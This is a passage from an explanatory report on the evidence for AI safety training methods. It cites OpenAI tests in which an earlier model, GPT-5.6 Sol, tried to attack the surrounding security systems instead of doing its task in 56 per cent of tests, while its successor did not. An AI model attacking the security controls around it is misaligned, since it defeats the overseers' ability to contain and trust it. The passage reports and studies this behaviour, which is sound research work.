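The pauses therefore show what the companies trusted in an emergency, but not which method prevents the most harm. Nobody trained the same model with and without a learned safety cost and counted the harmful attempts. The nearest figures come from OpenAI's tests of whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to do so in 56 per cent of tests, and its successor, Astra, in none. Training can evidently change this behaviour a great deal. However, OpenAI attributes Astra's improvement to several kinds of work, including changes to its initial training and more careful scoring during reinforcement learning. The tests were also run on trained models, so they did not count harmful attempts made during training.
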